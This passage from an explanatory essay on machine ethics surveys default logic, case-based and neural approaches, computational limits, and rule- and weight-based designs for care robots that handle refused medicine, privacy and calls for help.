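Now suppose Tom hears the news and tells Nadia not to come. Under a third default, default 1 no longer applies if Tom releases her. Logicians call this undercutting defeat. The promise now gives her no reason to go, much as the man had no reason to return the stolen book to the lender. Even if her mother recovered within the hour, Nadia would not be breaking her word by staying at home.

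The ranking can depend on the facts too, because Horty lets a program derive it by default reasoning. The programmer could make "default 2 ranks above default 1" a default itself, and add a stronger default that reverses the order if the illness is mild and Nadia's brother is already at the bedside. When both are true, the program concludes that she should keep her promise.

The same fact can even count for an act in one case and against it in another. Suppose the daughter's father says "go, and don't think about me". Under one default, his words can be a reason to go. Under another, which applies only if he has hidden every illness for years, they can be a reason to stay, and the first default no longer applies. Some philosophers would say that the real reason in the second case is his words combined with his habit of hiding illness, and that this combination always counts in favour of staying.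 Dancy rejects this view. One worry about it is that if reasons are such large combinations of facts, the same reason will seldom occur twice.

A finite set of principles can therefore produce reasons that appear, vanish and change direction, so holism alone does not establish particularism. But the logic does not supply the defaults or their ranking, and a particularist can say that the list of defaults for a real life would never end. Mark Lance and Margaret Little suggest that people rely on generalisations that hold under normal conditions. Lying is normally wrong, for example, but the rule no longer serves its purpose in a game where deception is part of the fun. On their view, much of the skill is recognising when conditions are normal, and a programmer would have to specify how to do that as well. Some robot designers have nonetheless written rules with stated defeaters.

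### Reasoning from past cases

A designer who can't list all the defaults may still be able to collect decisions about particular cases. In the mid-1990s the computer scientists Bruce McLaren and Kevin Ashley built Truth-Teller, a program that compared pairs of cases in which someone had to decide whether to tell the truth. In one case, a man who sells radios must decide whether to warn his brother, who has picked an expensive model, that it often breaks down. For each case, a person encoded the people involved, their relationships, the possible actions and the reasons for and against each action. The program then reported which reasons the two cases shared, which applied to only one of them, and which were stronger in one than in the other, but it did not give a verdict.

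McLaren and Ashley asked five professional ethicists to grade twenty of these comparisons for reasonableness, completeness and sensitivity to context. The average grades were a little over six out of ten, against about eight for two comparisons written by people with postgraduate training. This was a respectable result for a program with no general knowledge, and its subject matter included relationships from the start. Its main weakness was the encoding, because the program could use the fact that the customer was the salesman's brother only after someone had noticed that it mattered.

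Ilaria Canavotto and Horty proposed in 2022 that machines could learn from precedents roughly as common-law courts do. Each past decision comes with the factors on either side, the outcome, and the decision-maker's reason for it. The decision shows that this reason outranks all the opposing factors in that case taken together. Later decisions must be consistent with all earlier rankings.

Suppose that last year Nadia broke a promise to Tom because her mother was in hospital, even though Tom was counting on her. If her mother is in hospital again and the only opposing reason is a promise to Tom, the precedent requires the same decision. If Tom is in hospital too, the precedent doesn't settle the case, because nobody has yet ranked her mother's illness against his. Someone has to decide, and the decision adds a new ranking. One of Canavotto and Horty's applications is a robot childminder. Parents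 would not have to write a complete set of rules for it in advance.

The method keeps a machine consistent with what people have already decided. But personal cases nearly always contain some new factor, so the precedents often won't settle them. This is a serious limitation if the machine has to act alone, though it does no harm when the machine can ask Nadia. Like Truth-Teller, the method also depends on someone to supply the list of factors.

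*Moral Decision-Making by Analogy* compares programs that reason from single stored cases with programs that first merge similar cases into generalisations. All the programs were likely to find the right answer if the training set contained even one matching case. A designer may have no matching case for a dilemma like the daughter's.

### Guarini's network

A neural network can learn from moral verdicts without anyone stating the reasons for them. Dancy suggested that such networks might show how people could learn right from wrong without principles. The philosopher Guarini tested the idea on cases of killing and letting die. Graff reports that Guarini trained an early version of his network, published in 2006, on the intuitions of 60 college students, and that the network extended those intuitions to new cases with some accuracy.

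In a later version, the Moral Case Classifier, every case involved two people, Jack and Jill, one of whom killed the other or allowed the other to die. The network received each case one phrase at a time, including motives from a list of six and consequences from a list of eight. Its 24 hidden units combined each new phrase with a record of the previous ones. During training, the target output was 1 for permissible actions and −1 for impermissible ones. Guarini found that the network learned much faster if it also received verdicts on the incomplete case as the phrases came in, and that some networks could not learn without these verdicts.

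He used 59 cases for training and 267 for testing. Some resemble Judith Jarvis Thomson's thought experiment about abortion, in which you wake up connected to a violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. In the training cases, letting someone die to free oneself from an imposed burden was permissible, but killing for the same purpose was not. The network was trained on only four examples of each kind, and it classified all 33 test cases of each kind the same way as those examples.

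The effect of escaping a burden thus depended on the rest of the case. Guarini then tested the network on fragments of cases to find out how. It classified "Jack kills Jill" by itself as impermissible. When he replaced the verb with a meaningless filler and kept the freedom from a burden, it classified the result as permissible. He concludes that killing counted against an action and freedom from a burden counted in its favour, but that killing outweighed it in the final verdict. An analysis of the hidden units supports this. The more killing, revenge or suffering of innocents a case contained, the further it lay towards the impermissible end, which would be puzzling if the network treated every combination as an indivisible whole.

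Dancy's holism is more moderate than the indivisible-whole view, since he allows single facts to be reasons. Guarini agrees that one fact can change the force of another. Planning makes a killing worse if the killer is a bank robber, but it may make killing less bad in a just war by keeping the violence within the laws of war. It matters to him whether the list of facts that switch a reason on or off is "surveyable", meaning short enough to use as a premise in practical reasoning. If it is, people can state a standard and be guided by it. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, an earlier paper on such networks, also uses surveyable standards to question Dancy's particularism.

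The network shows that a machine can learn context-dependent verdicts from examples, and that people may then be able to describe what it learned in terms of ordinary reasons. It is weak evidence about morality itself, because Guarini chose both the verdicts and a vocabulary of only 18 phrases. The vocabulary had no phrase for a promise or an estranged son, so neither could affect the network's verdicts. The network also gave no reasons for its verdicts.

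### Seeing which facts matter

Unlike these older systems, a current language model can read Nadia's story in ordinary prose. The older systems all relied on a person to pick out the relevant facts first, which Graff argues is the hard part. Graff defines moral sensitivity as the practical skill of recognising which features of a situation matter morally and how. The idea comes from philosophers in Aristotle's tradition, such as John McDowell and Martha Nussbaum, who compare this skill to perception and deny that any set of rules could capture it.

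Graff's main example is a healthcare robot that reminds an elderly man to take his medicine and must decide whether to tell his family if he refuses. A programmer could write a rule to alert them whenever missing the medicine raises the risk of a fatal disease, but the right decision also depends on whether he is thinking clearly and whether his family is overbearing. Adding "if the family is appropriately concerned" would not solve the problem, because people show concern through their tone of voice, how often they visit and countless other ways, and the robot would need rules for recognising all of them.

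Nussbaum gives a reason to think that such rules could never be complete. What friends owe each other depends partly on a history that only they share, but a rule can mention only features that could occur again. Her objection goes beyond holism, which assumes that the same considerations recur and only their force changes. Horty's defaults do not directly resolve it. A default about promises covers Nadia's promise to Tom, but if the promise matters because of something that happened between them ten years ago, the program can't take that into account until someone describes it.

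Graff argues that a machine can learn the wrong lesson from examples because, as Wittgenstein observed, any finite set of examples can be extended to new cases in indefinitely many ways. Children still learn what adults mean, because they share many of our natural responses and because adults explain what was wrong, perhaps by asking how the child would feel if it happened to her. A network receives only a label. Graff imagines a robot trained to stop a patient on a strict diet from ordering foods that contain gluten. When gluten-free bread becomes available, the robot stops him from buying that too, because it had learned to react to things shaped like bread. Nobody could have detected this mistake from how the robot handled earlier cases.

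Graff concedes that a learned system could in principle act as well as a good human being, but argues that we couldn't know in advance that it would, and so would be unwilling to let it make decisions that matter to us. Graff therefore recommends moral machines only for limited domains where personal relationships matter little, such as disaster triage. Even public administration can require discretion. The Dutch tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of benefit fraud, partly because officials relied on checklists and algorithms instead of judging individual cases.

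This argument does not rule out functional moral agents, and some of its premises fit older machines better than current ones. Language models learn from text in which people explain why things are wrong, make excuses and argue about cases. Graff says we can't ask a network to imagine a situation from another person's point of view, but users now routinely ask language models to do this. A current model that could read the packet would be unlikely to make the mistake about the bread.

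Graff knew that language models had learned to write, but thought moral decisions were harder to learn because they also draw on sights, sounds and shared memories. This is still a difficulty for a robot in a patient's kitchen, but it matters less for an adviser that receives a written account of a dilemma. The account may leave out the most important fact, though a human friend reading it would have the same problem.

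The doubt about whether a model can handle new cases is harder to dismiss, and fluent explanations may even make it worse. We treat good reasons as a sign of competence because people who give them usually understand the next case too. A model trained on human explanations might produce the same reasons while its verdict depends on incidental wording. Changing one fact at a time, such as where the daughter's brother lives, can help expose this. Researchers have begun to measure language models' moral sensitivity this way.

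No number of tests can prove that a model will handle the next case well, but the same is true of a newly hired nurse. Graff replies that we can correct a person and see that she has understood. Users can now correct a model in words and get a sensible reply. Whether the correction lasts beyond that conversation depends on how its developers built the model, whereas we can expect a good nurse to remember the correction on her next shift.

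### Problems too large to solve

Even a machine that recognised all the relevant facts would have to work out what to do about them, and this can require too much computation. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, illustrates this with a salad bar. A diner who scores each ingredient separately can take the ones with high scores, and twice as many ingredients will take her twice as long. But sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may both be delicious alone and disgusting together. To be certain of the best salad, she must consider every combination, and *n* ingredients make 2ⁿ − 1 salads. At one second per salad, 30 ingredients would take her about 34 years.

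The effect of tomatoes or pineapple depends on context, as holists say the effect of a reason does. If any combination of facts could matter morally in its own way, 30 yes-or-no facts about Nadia, Tom and her mother would produce more than a billion cases, and no child or network could learn a separate verdict for each. Defaults avoid this problem because each one mentions only a few facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related argument for principles, that people could not judge new cases reliably unless a finite number of reasons, enablers and defeaters worked in regular ways. Critics reply that this exaggerates how reliable people are in unfamiliar cases. Still, both people and machines need some regularity to learn from examples.

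Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Stenseke analysed problems that arise in consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and found that most are intractable. A machine that aims at the best consequences has to search through combinations of actions and infer what each would cause. One that follows rules has to derive what they imply and anticipate what other people will do, and one that learns virtue from experience may need too many examples. Some of the problems are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every instance. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

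Faster hardware makes little difference. A computer that checked a billion salads per second would need 13 days for 50 ingredients and more than 36 years for 60. People seem to face the same limits. Computer scientists widely accept that the same problems are intractable for all reasonable models of computation, including neural networks, and this would apply to human thinking if it is a form of computation. Someone who believes that moral perception is not computation could reject this, but would then have to show that people actually find the best of a billion possible plans. Stenseke proposes that tractability should also limit what we can reasonably expect of a person who follows a moral theory.

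These results apply to the hardest instances and mostly to the search for the best possible answer. Nadia has perhaps five options on Friday evening, and she needs a good enough one before the last train leaves. People make such decisions manageable by considering only a few possibilities and relying on habits, rules and commitments. Because of her promise to Tom, Nadia did not need to consider what else she might do that evening until her mother fell ill.

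## Fixing weights and exceptions in advance

Designers of care robots try to settle their machines' decisions in advance. Some fix how much weight each duty gets. Others write rules and their exceptions, so that the machine only has to work out which situation it is in. Both methods have produced working programs, mostly for small decisions about medicine, privacy and calling for help. These decisions can still be personal, since two patients may refuse the same tablet for different reasons.

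### Scoring duties from −2 to +2

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson were among the first to build programs that give moral advice. *Machine Ethics in Care* (Misselhorn, 2024) traces their work from Jeremy, a program they wrote with Chris Armen and named after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. For each possible action, a user listed the people affected, rated how pleasant or unpleasant it would be for each of them from +2 to −2, and chose a low, medium or high probability. Jeremy then calculated which action had the best balance of pleasure over suffering.

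The Andersons came to doubt that utilitarianism was fair enough for this purpose and turned to the British philosopher W. D. Ross. Ross held that people have several prima facie duties, such as keeping promises and not causing harm, and that each is binding unless a weightier duty conflicts with it in a particular case. He thought people settle these conflicts by intuition. Since a program needs a principle to settle them, the Andersons tried to learn one from the judgements of ethics experts.

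They worked on one kind of medical dilemma, in which a patient has refused a treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties bear on the choice: respect for the patient's autonomy, non-maleficence (doing no harm) and beneficence (preventing harm and doing good). For each duty, an option scores +2 if it strongly fulfils the duty and −2 if it strongly violates it, with +1 and −1 for milder effects and 0 for no effect.

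In Misselhorn's example, a patient refuses on religious grounds to take an antibiotic that a doctor has prescribed to prevent complications. The complications would not be very serious, and the patient understands the risk. The scores are as follows:

| Option | Autonomy | Non-maleficence | Beneficence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Keep persuading | −1 | +1 | +1 |

Adding up each row gives 0 for accepting and +1 for persuading, so with equal weights the nurse should keep persuading. If autonomy counts double, accepting scores 2 and persuading scores 0. The answer depends on the weights, which the scores don't include.

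The Andersons took the weights from experts' verdicts. The scoring produces 18 case profiles. A program derived a general principle from the verdicts on four of them by inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that outputs a readable logical rule. The principle gave the correct verdict on the other 14. As the Andersons stated it in 2007, a health worker should challenge a refusal if it is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would do some harm or forgo a great benefit.

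Accepting the patient's refusal of antibiotics would do some harm, but he understands the risk and is acting on his own convictions, so his refusal is fully autonomous and the nurse should accept it. Misselhorn summarises the principle differently. In her version, carers may override a refusal if doing so violates autonomy only slightly and the patient would otherwise suffer some harm. Read literally, this means the nurse should try to persuade the patient, because persuasion scores only −1 on autonomy, which is a slight violation.

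The Andersons thought that nobody had stated this principle before, and hoped that machines might help people discover others. The test had only 18 profiles, all combinations of the same three duties, so the program could not be given a new kind of case.

### One antibiotic, three refusals

Suppose a second patient has the same infection, prescription and risk of complications. He has no religious objection, but his brother died in hospital soon after taking a similar tablet, and he is frightened of taking his. A nurse who thinks fear has overridden his judgement might enter +1 for accepting his refusal instead of +2. His refusal then counts as less than fully autonomous, and the principle favours trying to persuade him. Another nurse might think he is entitled to be guided by his brother's death and enter +2. The program would then recommend accepting his refusal, though it has no way of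 determining which nurse has understood him.

A third patient refuses because the tablets taste foul and he would rather put up with the infection. He too understands the risk, so accepting his refusal scores +2, as it did for the religious patient. But trying again to persuade him would only annoy him, while the religious patient might hear it as a request to betray the faith he shared with his late wife. A nurse could record this by scoring persuasion −2 for the religious patient and −1 for this one, but she would have to notice the difference and judge its size before the program starts.

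The scheme handles holism in the same way, because the person who enters the scores decides how a fact such as the brother's death counts in each case, much as someone had to encode the cases for Truth-Teller.

### From adviser to robot

The Andersons used the principle in several programs. MedEthEx, which advises health workers, asks about the morally relevant aspects of a case, applies the principle, and gives an answer with a justification. EthEl reminds elderly people to take their medicine and decides when to tell a relative or a doctor about a missed dose. A doctor or nurse enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm missing it could cause, the greatest benefit of taking it, and how long these effects take to appear. EthEl recalculates the scores as time passes and issues a reminder or a notification once that becomes the better option. A simpler device might call the doctor after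 three refusals of any medicine, which would be too soon for a vitamin tablet and too late for insulin.

The Andersons then installed the procedure on Nao, a robot 58 centimetres tall that can go to patients, bring them their medicine, talk to them and alert a nurse. Their later program, GenEth, starts without a list of duties. An ethicist describes cases to it in a dialogue, and it extracts both the duties and a principle for weighing them. The resulting principle for medication reminders compares two actions by the difference between their scores. One action is preferable to another if any of these conditions holds:

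- It is at least 1 point better on harm.
- It is at least 3 points better on benefit.
- It is no more than 1 point worse on harm, 3 points worse on benefit and 1 point worse on autonomy.

Under this principle, the robot alerts a doctor or nurse if missing the dose will do the patient any harm or deprive him of a large benefit. If he would lose only a small benefit, the robot accepts his decision.

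The same principle would work badly for the nurse with the antibiotic. Persuading scores 2 points better on harm than accepting a patient's refusal, so she would have to persuade every such patient, whatever his reasons. Reporting a missed dose usually intrudes on a patient less than pressing him to take it, so it makes sense that the two tasks need different principles.

### Whose weights they are

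Misselhorn objects that a machine of this kind imposes the experts' values on the patient. She draws on the philosopher John Rawls's "burdens of judgement", the reasons why careful and rational people still disagree about morality. The evidence is often complex and moral concepts are vague. People who agree on what matters may still weigh it differently, partly because they have lived different lives. Rawls did not conclude that nothing is right or wrong. Misselhorn infers from the disagreement that people have a right to make their own moral decisions. She thinks this right is especially strong in care, where many decisions mainly affect the person being cared for. She considers it paternalistic for experts alone to determine what matters in that person's situation and what follows from it. The Andersons have since given public opinion some weight through crowd-sourced data, but in her view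 this only adds the majority's opinion to the experts'.

The Andersons reply that they use only cases in which ethicists agree on a clear answer, and that a machine should not act by itself where the experts disagree. This limit is sensible for a robot that carries tablets, but it excludes most personal dilemmas, including the daughter's choice between her father and the post abroad. Agreement about a profile also doesn't settle how to score a particular patient. Every ethicist might accept that a fully autonomous refusal should stand when the harm is slight, yet still disagree about whether the frightened man's refusal is fully autonomous.

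Misselhorn also thinks three duties are too few. Beneficence has to cover physical health and psychological wellbeing, and it is unclear where dignity, privacy, company and play belong. A designer could add duties for all of these, but each new duty multiplies the combinations that experts would have to judge.

### The curtain rule

*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) introduced SLEEC rules, a newer method that doesn't use numerical weights. The rules cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Each rule gives a default response to an event, followed by defeaters like those in Horty's default logic, which cancel the default or replace it with another response.

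Their main example is a robot that helps someone to get dressed at home. They build up one of its rules in three steps:

1. When the user tells the robot to open the curtains, the robot opens them. This respects her autonomy.
2. Unless she is undressed, in which case the robot keeps them closed and tells her why. This protects her privacy.
3. Unless she is highly distressed, in which case the robot opens them. Townsend and colleagues add this because a refusal might upset her badly enough to do her psychological harm.

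Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems*, state exactly which response applies. The robot goes through the exceptions in order and stops at the first one whose condition is false. It then gives the last response it reached. If C₁ means that the user is undressed and C₂ that she is highly distressed, the rule works like this:

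| User | C₁ | C₂ | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dressed | false | not considered | Open the curtains |
| Undressed and calm | true | false | Keep them closed and explain why |
| Undressed and highly distressed | true | true | Open the curtains |

In the version Casadei and colleagues use, the robot also warns an undressed, distressed user before opening the curtains. A dressed user gets no warning, however upset she is, because the robot checks for distress only if the user is undressed.

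The designers settle a conflict of values for every user when they order the exceptions. They rank privacy above the user's instructions, and relief from distress above privacy. A retired life model who has never minded who sees her might tell the robot to open the curtains while she is undressed, and it would refuse. It would comply if she became highly distressed, but that is an odd requirement for a calm adult who knows what she wants. The designers could easily add an exception for users who have said they don't mind being seen, but they would have to anticipate such users.

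### How people write the rules

Townsend and colleagues propose a procedure in five stages. Users, carers, lawyers, ethicists, engineers and others first choose the principles that matter for the robot's task. They then choose a practical stand-in for each principle and match it to what the robot can do. For example, consent stands in for autonomy, and speech recognition allows the robot to register consent. This produces simple rules such as the first version of the curtain rule. In the third stage, participants look for concerns that each rule raises, and in the fourth they identify conflicts between principles and try to resolve them with defeaters. Finally, they check the longer rule for new concerns and repeat the process until further changes no longer seem to improve the rule.

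Many of the resulting exceptions depend on ordinary facts about the situation. For instance, the robot closes the curtains before it dresses someone, unless the room is on the third floor or above. Townsend and colleagues accept that nobody can be sure of having found every exception. A principle that contained all its exceptions would be too long for anyone to learn or use. They also expect some participants to keep disagreeing, but think the procedure is still useful if it shows where the disagreement lies.

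A later paper allows a direct comparison with the Andersons. Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, write rules for a care robot whose user refuses medicine:

- If the medicine is critical and urgent, such as an asthma inhaler, the robot administers it and calls for support at once.
- If the medicine is critical but less urgent, the robot waits two hours before it administers the medicine and calls for support.
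- If the medicine is not critical, such as a vitamin tablet, the robot does not administer it and counts the refusals. After a set number in a row, for example ten, it contacts the support team.

Townsend and colleagues give an antibiotic as their example of a medicine that is critical but not urgent. The robot would therefore leave the religious patient, the frightened patient and the one who dislikes the taste alone for two hours, then give each of them the tablet and call for support. The rules depend on the medicine and the number of refusals, not on why the patient refused. The Andersons' principle can at least take the reason into account, provided that somebody supplies the score. Townsend and colleagues offer the rules as an illustration and leave consultation with stakeholders for later work. Patients might well object to a robot that administers medicine to a competent adult who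 has refused it.

### Finding conflicts between rules

Rules that look sensible one at a time can be impossible to follow together. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, illustrate this with ALMI, a prototype robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. It helps its user to cook a simple pasta dish and calls for help in an emergency. Two of its rules are:

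- When the smoke alarm goes off, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- When the user is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the user does not agree, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

Suppose the user falls at noon and tells the robot not to call anyone. One rule then bars the robot from calling before 12:04. If the smoke alarm goes off at 12:01, another rule requires the robot to call by 12:03, so it can't obey both. Software can find such conflicts by translating the rules into a formal language for timed events and running a program called a model checker, which searches for a sequence of events in which two rules clash. Calinescu and colleagues resolve the robot's conflict by shortening the ban on calling to one minute. Even if the alarm sounds at noon, the ban ends at 12:01 and the robot has until 12:02 to call.

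Another tool checks the full rule set against the purposes the designers recorded for the robot. It found that ALMI could never call for help for someone who had passed out, because an unconscious person cannot consent. The corrected rule forbids calling for help without consent only if the user is responsive. The robot therefore needs a new way to check responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" and detecting whether the user answers.

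Engineers can also check a planned design against the rules before building it. In one design for ALMI, the robot was slow to abandon its cooking errand when the user fell. The software produced a sequence of events in which the call for help came after the four-minute limit.

These tools are good at catching mistakes that the designers would recognise, but they cannot show whether a rule suits the man on the floor. He may refuse help because he has lain down to stretch his back, or because he thinks one more fall will put him in a nursing home. The robot obeys either refusal for one minute, after which the rule neither requires nor forbids a call.

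After a tool finds a conflict, people still have to decide which demand takes priority. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) studies a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's vital signs. The patient can withdraw consent to full monitoring and allow only part of it. The study's software found that the patient could do this while the network was tracking them outdoors, in which case one rule would require the tracking to stop and another would require it to continue.

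Two experts in software requirements and the network's engineer negotiated a solution without any patients taking part. The engineer explained that switching off the sensors would undermine the system's main function. They agreed that the network would anonymise the data and change how it transmitted them, and they dropped the restriction on outdoor tracking. This result might satisfy a patient who withdrew consent because she didn't want strangers to know who she was, but it would not satisfy one who just wanted to go for a walk without being monitored.

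### Enforcing rules while the robot runs

The rules also have to control the robot once it is in use. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) built a separate program that monitors a robot and intervenes when a rule applies. The program turns sensor readings into conditions such as "the user is not exercising" and uses the rules to determine what the robot must do. It then sends the robot the corresponding tasks, which override the robot's planned ones. Because the rules are separate from the robot's main software, people can change them without rewriting that software. Casadei and colleagues instead have programmers write a version of the robot's behaviour for each exception, and the robot switches between versions as conditions change.

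De Sanctis and colleagues wrote nine rules for a robot that supports diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre. They simulated 750 situations with randomly chosen conditions, and the program selected the expected response in every one, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds. Processing time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses but remained negligible for rule sets of the size designers have written so far. Processing time is therefore unlikely to stop anyone from adding exceptions for individual users.

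The perfect score shows that the program applied the rules correctly, not that the rules were right. One rule covers a patient who is not exercising. If he has done fewer repetitions than planned, the robot encourages him. If it has already encouraged him, it asks how he wants to continue. If he also has a physical problem from the exercises, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. Each exception applies only if the earlier conditions are also met, so a patient who stops early because his knee hurts first gets encouragement.

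De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid needless interruptions, and they leave severe physical problems to the robot's other software. They revised the rules after interviewing four academic experts, whose fields included logic and software engineering. They did not interview patients or nurses, who might have worried more about the knee.

### Rules that differ between users

Some of the rehabilitation robot's rules already depend on the patient's preferences. Before a training session, the robot greets him in his own language and closes the door if he cares about privacy. If the room is too warm, it asks whether it may keep the door open. If he refuses, it closes the door and alerts a nurse instead of starting the session. When he complains of being tired, it encourages him unless he has said he likes to exercise in silence. Each preference is another condition in a rule, and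 designers can include it because they know patients differ in this respect.

But preferences often come in degrees. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, rewrite the curtain rule using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. The user gives each type of clothing a number between 0 and 1 and sets a threshold for being dressed. In their example, the threshold is 0.8, and a dress scores 1, a nightgown 0.8, trousers 0.5, a T-shirt 0.4 and socks 0.1. A T-shirt and trousers add up to 0.9, so the robot counts the user as dressed and opens the curtains. Several pairs of socks still count as 0.1. If a more modest user gave nightgowns 0.5, the robot would keep the curtains closed while she wore only a nightgown.

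This improves on a single definition of "undressed" because the user supplies the numbers herself. The retired life model could set her threshold close to zero. Distress is harder to handle this way. Assadi and Inverardi calculate it from the user's age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature, and the robot opens the curtains for an undressed user if the result is above 0.6, as it is in their worked example (0.635). But a fever can raise the temperature and heart rate of someone who is content with closed curtains, and someone with a steady pulse may be miserable. The designers also set the distress threshold themselves, although people surely differ in how much distress they would accept for privacy.

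Calinescu and colleagues list adaptation to individual users as an unsolved problem, because a user's social and cultural preferences may be unknown until the robot is in the user's home. The robot then has to detect those preferences and change its behaviour without losing the guarantees the designers obtained by checking the original rules. De Sanctis and colleagues suggest that their system could adopt rules for individual users, or even negotiate with a user about what to do, but they have not tested either idea.

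### Which differences a designer can foresee

Suppose the daughter takes the post abroad and leaves a care robot with her father. Its designers have never met him, but they can foresee much about him. They know that people speak different languages, want more or less privacy and dislike being encouraged at the wrong moment. These differences recur from one user to the next, and a sensor or a simple question can usually reveal them. Designers can leave a setting to be filled in for each user, such as the threshold for being dressed, so they don't need to guess.

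They can also write an exception that covers wishes nobody has foreseen. For example, another of the dressing robot's rules tells it to choose clothes that suit the user's culture and gender unless the user advises otherwise. This works well for clothes, because little can go wrong if the robot accepts what the user says, but less well for falls and refused medicine, where the difficulty is deciding whether to accept it.

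The father might fall, answer the robot clearly and forbid it to call anyone because he is afraid that his daughter will hear about the fall and give up her post. The designers could easily have foreseen that a user might refuse help, but to foresee this reason they would have needed to know about the post, the two earlier offers she turned down for his sake, and his habit of hiding illness. They might have written a general exception for users who refuse help to protect someone else, but a camera and a heart monitor can't detect that motive. Even if the robot could detect it, the designers would have to decide how it should respond, because a father who refuses help for this reason may be making a generous choice that others should respect, or may have spent years persuading himself that he is a burden.

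A designer may also know that users rank their values differently but not know how any particular user ranks them. The father might accept considerable danger to keep his privacy, while his neighbour, with the same robot and the same bad hip, would want an ambulance at once. Any fixed order of exceptions would be wrong for one of them, so the robot has to learn the order from each man. Misselhorn proposes combining a fixed list of values that matter in care with weights that the machine learns from its user.

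## Fitting the machine to one person's values

Misselhorn calls a machine that learns its user's weights in this way a "moral avatar", meaning an extension of the user's moral character. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers choose a fixed list of values. Misselhorn takes hers from the capabilities approach of Martha Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen, who ask what people must be able to do and be in order to flourish. The list includes life, bodily health and integrity, the use of one's mind and senses, and the chance to form one's own idea of a good life.
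2. Researchers interview people who need care, or bring them together in focus groups, to find out what these values mean in their daily lives. Bodily integrity might turn out to depend mostly on who helps with washing.
3. Designers write scenarios about everyday care in which the values conflict.
4. Each new user chooses what the machine should do in the scenarios. From these choices the machine infers a value profile, a record of which values the user holds and how he ranks them.
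5. The machine applies the profile to new situations and keeps revising it as the user comments on its decisions.
6. The user can override any decision at any time.

The fixed list of values stops the machine from satisfying whatever preferences its user has. Misselhorn thinks a care system should disregard a wish to injure or insult other people, for example. A list with several values also avoids a weakness of the Utilibot, a care robot that Christopher Cloos proposed in 2005. The Utilibot would track its user's pulse, blood pressure and other vital signs, and choose whatever best promoted the user's health and wellbeing. It might detect an approaching heart attack, but it would have to monitor the user constantly, and Cloos did not ask how this would affect the user's privacy.

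Misselhorn admits that going through scenarios is cumbersome, but she prefers it to inferring values from behaviour, because a machine that watched its users to learn their values might violate their privacy before learning that they cared about privacy. She intends the avatar for people who are physically frail but can still make fundamental decisions about their lives, which excludes many users with dementia.

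### A man who has stopped moving

Suppose the daughter has gone abroad, and her father and his neighbour each have a robot of this kind. One afternoon, each man has sat motionless in his armchair for twenty minutes. Misselhorn uses a motionless user as an example of a conflict between values, but she gives no formula for resolving it. In a simple version, the robot could score each response for health and for privacy, multiply the scores by the user's weights (H for health and P for privacy), and choose the highest total:

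| Response | Health | Privacy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | −1 | +1 | P − H |
| Ask from the doorway whether he is all right | +1 | 0 | H |
| Send pictures to a nurse | +2 | −2 | 2H − 2P |

Waiting scores higher than asking if the privacy weight P is more than twice the health weight H, and sending pictures scores higher than asking if H is more than twice P. A user's answer to a single scenario about this situation therefore places them in one of three groups. During setup, the father chose waiting and the neighbour chose sending pictures. Suppose the father's robot gives health a weight of 1 and privacy a weight of 3. Waiting then scores 2, asking 1 and sending pictures −4, so the robot waits. With the weights reversed, the neighbour's robot gets scores of −2, 3 and 4, so it sends the nurse pictures.

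The father's ranking delays help without preventing it. After an hour, a nap is a less likely explanation, and waiting might score −3 for health. This lowers the total for waiting to 0, so the robot asks him whether he is all right. If he doesn't answer, the health scores might change to −8 for waiting and +8 for sending pictures, and asking again would gain nothing. The totals are then −5 for waiting, 0 for asking and 2 for sending pictures, so the robot calls the nurse.

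The father can dismiss the robot when it speaks to him, but only if he is conscious. He therefore can't override it when he most needs it to be right. Misselhorn accepts that the avatar will sometimes misjudge its user, and sees its role as deciding when the user can't. The father may be able to correct it the next day, if he has come to no harm.

The profile can also be wrong about why he chose to wait. Perhaps he did so only to keep his daughter from coming home, but the robot would record a high weight for privacy. If she later convinced him that she was staying abroad whatever happened, he would no longer have a reason to wait, but the robot would still leave him alone in his chair. Choices between scenarios only rank the values on the list, so the designers should let users say why they chose.

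### Robots with adjustable characters

Some designers let people set a robot's priorities directly. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, gave a simulated care robot a "character" with three settings: how much weight it gives to a resident's autonomy, how much it gives to the resident's wellbeing, and how much risk it accepts. Virtue ethicists judge people by their character and hold that people learn to act well by observing good examples. The robot's examples were stored cases judged by a practitioner with more than ten years' experience in elder care.

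The robot reminds a resident to take his medicine. He postpones the reminder once and then acknowledges it, but doesn't take the medicine. The robot can report this to a care worker, remind him again, or log the missed dose and do nothing more. A built-in rule requires a report. The robot breaks this rule only if the most similar stored cases support doing so and the result stays within the limits its character sets for autonomy, wellbeing and risk.

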